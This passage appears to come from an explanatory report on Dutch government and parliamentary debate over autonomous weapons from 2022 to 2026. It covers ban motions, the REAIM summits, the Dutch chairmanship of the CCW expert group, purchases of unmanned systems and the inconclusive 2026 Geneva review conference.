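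Hoekstra told those who wanted to act through NATO that the difference was almost theoretical, since the Netherlands worked with largely the same countries in the UN, including France and Germany. The partners were largely the same, but the choice of forum matters a good deal because Russia can block a decision in the CCW and has no vote in NATO. Hoekstra did not make the promise Valstar had asked for.

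The critics had some support inside the army. In their paper the following month, Rademaker and Mevissen called the CCW necessary but doubted that it was enough on its own. They also thought existing rules were probably insufficient for autonomous weapons. However, they did not call for a separate treaty, and they also considered voluntary measures such as codes of conduct. They complained that talk of "killer robots" had given the public too narrow a view of military robots, most of which are not weapons.

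Hoekstra rejected a proposed rule that people may never be targets, preferring to follow the law of war. He was right that the rule would go further than that law, which allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers. PAX intended it to go further, on grounds of dignity, but Hoekstra did not discuss that argument.

Hoekstra also declined to specify when human judgement was needed. He said experts disagreed about whether it should come early in the process, just before the attack, or at both points. PAX and the government had been arguing about this question since 2015, and Hoekstra wanted to leave it to further discussion with experts and ethicists.

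#### Ollongren's replies

Ollongren said that the Netherlands had essentially no weapons that met the definition of autonomous. She described autonomous systems as "self-thinking" and contrasted them with the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, which she said always remain under human control. The Red Cross uses a broader definition of autonomous weapons that includes the Goalkeeper.

Ollongren argued that failing to invest in the technology was a security risk, because it would advance with or without the Netherlands. She said only a partially autonomous system could react fast enough to a hypersonic missile. She also saw benefits in sea-mine clearance, logistics robots and combat vehicles, but did not mention the four armed robots then in Lithuania. She listed three safeguards: human control from the research stage onwards, a legal review before the armed forces may use a weapon, and training.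 This partly answered Belhaj, but Ollongren did not promise to wait until the concept of meaningful human control was fully worked out.

Van Dijk had also asked about remote warfare, including whether it lowers the threshold for using force. Ollongren replied that F-16s and Reaper drones are neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous, and that the same legal and ethical framework applies at any distance. She described the law correctly but did not address whether governments would become readier to fight. Her classification of the Reaper was also open to dispute, since Hammelburg, Van Dijk and Piri (2022) had written in a motion that the AIV, among others, counted *armed* Reapers as partially autonomous weapons.

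### Three types of loitering munition

Van Dijk pointed out that the AIRCW, an advisory committee of the defence ministry itself, had found that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, or soldiers who are still fighting from those who are out of action. Ollongren answered that the committee's advice was specifically about loitering munitions. It distinguished three types:

1. The weapon attacks only after a person orders it to.
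2. The weapon selects and attacks a target by itself, using pre-programmed criteria, but a person may still be able to stop it.
3. The weapon selects and attacks a target by itself, using pre-programmed criteria, with no such possibility of stopping it.

The committee found fewer serious legal and ethical objections to the first type than to the other two. Ollongren called the advice useful and said the ministry would take it into account, but she did not rule out buying any of the three.

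The ranking fits poorly with the Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon, which would separate the third type from the first two. The committee saw an important difference between the first type, which waits for an order, and the second, which selects and attacks targets by itself. PAX and the Red Cross made the same distinction. But the committee did not conclude that the second and third types were unlawful, or that a person's ability to stop an attack makes no difference.

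### The December motion and the reporting promise

Van Dijk was not satisfied and requested a short follow-up debate, which took place on 22 December. He was the only House member to speak and proposed the only motion. In *Motie van de leden Jasper van Dijk en Hammelburg*, Van Dijk and Hammelburg (2022) asked the government to work urgently with like-minded states for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, "if necessary outside the CCW". They cited the speed of the technology and the CCW's consensus rule.

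Hoekstra advised the House to reject the motion. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Autonome wapens*, he said that the cabinet wanted to argue for regulation first, and that banning "all" autonomous weapons was unwise and not feasible at the time. But Van Dijk and Alexander Hammelburg of D66 had asked for a ban only on *fully* autonomous weapons, which the cabinet had supported since June. Their motion added the option of leaving the CCW. In October Hoekstra had given reasons against that option, and in December he only referred back to them.

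The House rejected the motion the same day. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022) lists the parties in favour, which together held 74 of the 150 seats. They ranged from the SP and GroenLinks to the right-wing JA21 and FVD. D66 voted in favour, although it was in the coalition and Ollongren was one of its ministers. The VVD and CDA voted against.

Belhaj had more success with a request about what the government tells parliament. Under Article 100 of the constitution, the government must inform parliament before it sends forces abroad to uphold the international legal order. In *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s*, Van Ginneken, Belhaj and colleagues (2021) had asked ministers to discuss partially autonomous weapons in the letters that give this notice. Belhaj raised the matter again at the October debate and wanted the letters to cover joint missions in which only an ally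 uses such weapons. Ollongren was sympathetic but promised only to look into it and report back by 15 January 2023.

Hoekstra and Ollongren answered on 26 January in a letter mainly about an upcoming conference on military AI, Rijksoverheid's *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023). They wrote that whenever the cabinet decided to use a partially autonomous weapon on an Article 100 mission, its letter to parliament would discuss the weapon and its complexities. This granted the motion's main request, but they did not mention weapons used only by allies. The commitment also depends on what the government counts as partially autonomous, and Ollongren had already excluded the Reaper. It would probably not have covered the Lithuania trial either, since soldiers operated the guns and the army had sent the robots for an experiment.

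## Expansion of unmanned forces and the push for a treaty, 2023 to 2026

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Hoekstra and Ollongren had written about in January 2023, took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February. It drew 80 government delegations and about 2,000 participants. Over the next three years the Dutch government took a leading part in talks about military AI in general. The ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it had supported since 2022, depended on slower talks in the CCW. By 2026 the armed forces planned to rely on unmanned systems for much of their work.

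### The summit and the written answers of 2023

At the summit the cabinet sought support for a "Call to Action", in which countries committed themselves to a process for making the military use of AI responsible. Nearly 60 countries joined, including the United States and China. The Call to Action is voluntary, and a country could sign it and still build a guard robot that fires at soldiers on its own, as long as it considered this responsible. The treaty PAX had proposed in 2021 would be legally binding and would ban some weapons outright, including every autonomous weapon that targets people.

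Four days after the summit, Alexander Hammelburg of D66 asked why the cabinet had not sought a political commitment there to ban fully autonomous weapons. Ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren replied in April that they had chosen a broad approach to put the subject higher on the international agenda and so contribute to stronger regulation in time (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023). They also thought the Call to Action was compatible with working for a ban. It was, but that doesn't show that the summit brought a ban closer. The United States and China had joined a text that did not require them to give up any weapon.

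Hammelburg asked repeatedly about *fully* autonomous weapons. The ministers answered that they wanted to ban autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in line with international law" and regulate the rest. They pointed out that countries had not agreed on where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins, or on what "meaningful human control" means. Their proposed ban does not depend on the distinction between full and partial autonomy. It also does not describe autonomous weapons as ones that write their own rules, a description PAX had found too extreme. But the law of war already forbids the use of weapons that cannot comply with it, and a government convinced that its guard robot could tell soldiers from civilians would conclude that the ban did not apply to the robot.

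The ministers still doubted that a treaty could work without the major powers, and still saw little support for talks outside the CCW. They cited two things as evidence of their efforts: a joint statement on autonomous weapons that the Netherlands and 69 other countries had made at the UN in 2022, and a regional conference in Costa Rica. Supporters of a separate process could see the 70 countries as a possible coalition, although signing a statement is a much smaller step than negotiating without Russia and the United States.

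### Two tracks at the United Nations

In a letter of 15 December 2025, defence minister Ruben Brekelmans and foreign minister David van Weel described military AI and autonomous weapons as "separate and complementary" subjects (Ministeries van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025). They were reporting on a motion by Olger van Dijk of the centrist party NSC (not Jasper van Dijk, who submitted the SP's 2022 motion), which the House had adopted on 4 December 2024. The motion asked the government to keep a leading role in the dialogue on military AI and to arrive at international norms "if possible". This was a much easier request to meet than the one for a treaty "if necessary outside the CCW", which the House had narrowly rejected two years before.

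The ministers reported several developments on military AI. In September 2024, 61 countries signed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a second summit, held in Seoul and co-hosted by the Netherlands. It contains principles on explainable, traceable and reliable AI and on human involvement in the use of autonomous functions. That year the Netherlands and South Korea also proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, which passed by a large majority. It confirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. A second resolution in 2025 called for three days of informal talks in Geneva. An independent commission that the Dutch foreign minister had launched in 2023 published its recommendations in September 2025, and the Ministry of Defence was studying how to apply those meant for armed forces.

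The Netherlands took on the chairmanship of the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons for 2024 to 2026. The group sought consensus on the elements of a possible future agreement, including a definition, prohibitions, rules for weapons that were not prohibited, and the role of human judgement. The chairmanship gave Dutch diplomats influence over the text, but it also made them unlikely leaders of a breakaway process, since a chair who needs every state's consent can hardly campaign to proceed without some of them. Brekelmans and Van Weel repeated that the states developing or using these weapons had to take part. They also warned that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for international norms, and that the Netherlands must not fall behind in military AI.

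PAX likewise wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for the others, though it still defines autonomy more broadly than the Dutch government. It blames a small minority of states for the lack of progress in the CCW and puts more hope in the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. In 2024 the Assembly set up open informal consultations on autonomous weapons, and PAX expects these to add pressure for a treaty.

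PAX also argues that autonomous weapons are already in use. It cites the Kargu, a loitering munition that appeared in Libya. According to a UN report, users had programmed it to attack without needing a data link to the operator. A weapon that worked this way would be autonomous under both the Dutch definition and PAX's, because nobody could call off the attack without a link. The report does not by itself prove that a Kargu found and hit someone without human approval.

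### The debate of January 2026

On 28 January 2026 two House committees discussed the December letter together with a new cyber strategy, and members spent most of their speeches on the strategy. According to the Tweede Kamer, Van Lanschot of the CDA encouraged the cabinet to keep leading the international dialogue. He added that AI must never fully replace human judgement, least of all in matters of life and death, and asked how the ministry checked its use of AI against the law of war. His principle would rule out less than PAX wants, because even a decision taken long before the attack involves some human judgement.

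Erkens of the VVD called the focus on human control praiseworthy but warned against naivety. Both Russia and Ukraine were using AI to guide loitering munitions in the last phase of flight, which lets them get around electronic jamming. He also saw a clear trend towards automating target selection and battlefield decisions. He said the German company Helsing was warning that swarms able to decide faster than any human might be only months away. He asked whether the Netherlands was restricting its own companies unnecessarily when Russia would not hold back.

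His example covers two different kinds of weapon. In the first, an operator picks a tank and the software keeps the munition on course after the enemy jams the link, so a person has still chosen the target, much as with an older guided missile. In the second, the munition searches for a tank by itself, so the software selects the target and PAX's proposed rules would apply. Jamming is a good military reason for the first kind of autonomy, but it is also a reason to want the second, so critics worry that the first will lead to the second.

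Van Duijvenvoorde of the right-wing FVD shared some of Erkens's concern and asked the minister to seek more room for defence in the EU's AI rules. Belhirch of D66 asked whether the ministry's supplier requirements explicitly covered international law and human rights. She was particularly concerned about Palantir, an American data company that works for the US armed forces and immigration service.

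### The American unmanned combat aircraft

Dependence on American companies became the main issue that spring. In December 2025 the ministry had explained to the House why it wanted to join the research phase of the US programme for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), unmanned aircraft designed to operate with manned fighters. On 18 March 2026 the investigative radio programme Argos reported that the Netherlands wanted to buy American unmanned combat aircraft "full of AI". A day later the ministry sent the House another letter, saying it was making an exception by informing members in advance, for the sake of transparency.

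Laurens Dassen, of the pro-European party Volt, doubted that explanation. In 21 written questions, Dassen (2026) asked whether the ministry had written only because Argos had started asking questions. He also asked what the budget of €50 million to €100 million was for, whether it would pay for two test aircraft, why the December letter had not mentioned them, and how the Netherlands could still withdraw. The ministry had written that two European programmes currently offered no way to join such research. Dassen asked why it had not set up something with other countries instead.

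In questions about the suppliers' ethics, he quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American arms company Anduril, as saying that "there's no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if that technology lets people claim that no robot decides who dies. He also asked how the cooperation fitted with a REAIM declaration that the Netherlands had signed and the United States had not, presumably the one from the third summit, in Spain that February.

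None of the 21 questions covered what the aircraft would be allowed to decide for themselves or who would approve an attack, so the dispute was mostly about money, openness and dependence. It would also have arisen over remotely piloted aircraft. But dependence affects control, because the Dutch air force would find it hard to check how an aircraft selects targets if an American company kept the software details secret. In 2022 ministers had promised that military AI would always be traceable and explainable, and had warned against relying completely on an ally for certain technologies. Dassen's question about who would own the knowledge from the programme is relevant to both the promise and the warning.

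The ministry answered the defence committee's questions on 7 April, and the aircraft were on the agenda again at a debate on 10 June. The state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, defended buying American weapons in general, according to the Tweede Kamer. He said American capabilities were still indispensable in several areas and the Netherlands could not undo three decades of cuts in one term. It had to buy what was available now while developing European alternatives. He said he shared Dassen's fear that dependence would become a self-fulfilling prophecy, but cited the troubled Franco-German fighter project as proof that European cooperation does not always succeed.

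### Unmanned systems as the standard

On 29 June 2026, defence minister Dilan Yeşilgöz and Boswijk presented a new defence white paper. Drones, unmanned vehicles and boats were to become standard equipment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Onbemande systemen worden de norm bij de Nederlandse krijgsmacht* (2026). Unmanned systems should produce more than half of the armed forces' operational effects within five years, Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal* reported on 30 June.

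A force could meet this target with remotely controlled machines, but it would need many operators. The army argued in 2021 that robots would help it cope with thousands of vacancies, but they help less if each one needs a soldier to control it. The need for operators and the problem of jamming give the armed forces practical reasons to automate more, whatever their policy on human control.

Yeşilgöz and Boswijk announced three investments in a letter to the House from the Ministerie van Defensie (2026) on 2 July:

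- **Long-range weapons:** Dutch companies will develop and produce long-range drones for the armed forces between 2027 and 2031, with just over €150 million and a special army unit to test and use them.
- **Ground systems:** the ministry would talk to companies that summer about speeding up the development of unmanned ground vehicles, and would connect this to the needs of the new tank battalion and the armoured infantry.
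- **Drone software:** the ministry will develop software for using drones on the battlefield with the Dutch company Intelic.

The ministers attached no sum to the ground systems and did not say whether any would carry weapons. A tank battalion could use robots to fight, bring ammunition or scout ahead, so the announcement was not yet a decision to buy more vehicles like those the army had armed in Lithuania. The long-range drones are explicitly weapons, but the ministers wrote about production, supply and speed and did not mention human control anywhere in the letter.

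They justified the speed by pointing to the war in Ukraine, where both sides constantly adapt their drones. They also described a deadlock in the Netherlands, where companies could not build an industry without orders and the ministry would buy only products that were already good enough. To break it, the ministry planned to stop ordering specific drones. It would instead ask companies for an "operational effect" and work with them for years to keep improving the products.

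PAX's old fear that the human role would shrink with each new version becomes more pressing under this plan, because new versions would arrive constantly. The plan also complicates the legal review of new weapons. After a lawyer approves a drone in January, a software update by June might let it recognise more kinds of target or need less confirmation from its operator. The review would have to be repeated after every update that changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

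### Boswijk in parliament and in government

The state secretary is Derk Boswijk, who spoke for the CDA in October 2022. In a defence budget debate in the Tweede Kamer, the chair noted that he now sat on the government's side of the chamber.

His views had mostly stayed the same since he was a member of parliament. In June 2026 he argued that the country that adapts fastest wins a war, not the one with the best equipment. The July investments follow from this view and from his concerns in 2022 about sparing soldiers and not leaving the country vulnerable. His emphasis on allies had shifted, though. As a member of parliament he supported signing a treaty only together with NATO, whereas as state secretary he spent much of the June debate on reducing dependence on the United States.

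In 2022 he could imagine separate rules for autonomous weapons that drive around, but the July letter did not mention this idea. As state secretary he was now promoting vehicles to which such rules might apply. This did not contradict his earlier position, since he had never proposed banning them. Still, the letter would have been an obvious place to return to the idea.

### The October letter and PAX's test

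On 24 September the House's defence committee asked the cabinet to explain in writing how it dealt with risks, including safety and legal ones, when developing, buying and using unmanned systems. The Ministry of Defence responded on 15 October with *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026).

By PAX's standard, users must be able to foresee the effects of an attack. The three safeguards Ollongren had listed in 2022 would help with this but would not ensure it. For example, a commander might send an armed ground robot to destroy enemy vehicles along three kilometres of road for two hours, without approving each shot. Human control from the research stage can keep dangerous functions out of the robot, a legal review can establish that it can distinguish a tank from a bus, and training can teach the commander how often it confuses the two. Even with all three, the commander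 would not know whether a bus full of refugees would be standing next to a tank ninety minutes into the mission.

To meet PAX's standard, the commander would need to set limits for this mission. Ten minutes on a road watched by a drone might be acceptable, but two hours on an unobserved road probably would not. In 2022 the cabinet had accepted duration and area as criteria but set no fixed limits for them. PAX wants a treaty to oblige users to set limits that make the effects foreseeable each time, which a general promise of human judgement does not require.

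This test adds little for a robot that a soldier aims and fires, because the soldier decides on each shot. The safeguards also do not address PAX's objection that unmanned weapons lower the threshold for war.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Dutch chairmanship of the expert group was due to end in September, and the CCW review conference in Geneva was to decide what should follow. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign PAX had helped found, reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported a legally binding agreement by the middle of the conference. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one.

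The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report. The 128 parties will continue talks until 2028. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributed the outcome to Russia, which had blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also named the United States among the opponents.

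Seven countries had led the push for a binding treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Belgium, Brazil and Mexico were also on the list of possible partners that Jasper van Dijk had given Hoekstra in 2022. The Netherlands was not among the seven, but this does not mean it opposed a treaty, since many countries outside the group wanted one. Belgium's role shows, however, that a NATO member could lead the effort without waiting for the United States.

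The result supports PAX's criticism of the cabinet's strategy. Since 2022 ministers had counted on persuading the major powers inside the CCW, but Russia could still stop the negotiations even after the Netherlands had chaired the expert group. The ministers' doubt about a treaty among willing countries also remains, because such a treaty would not bind the Russian army, which Dutch soldiers are most likely to face.
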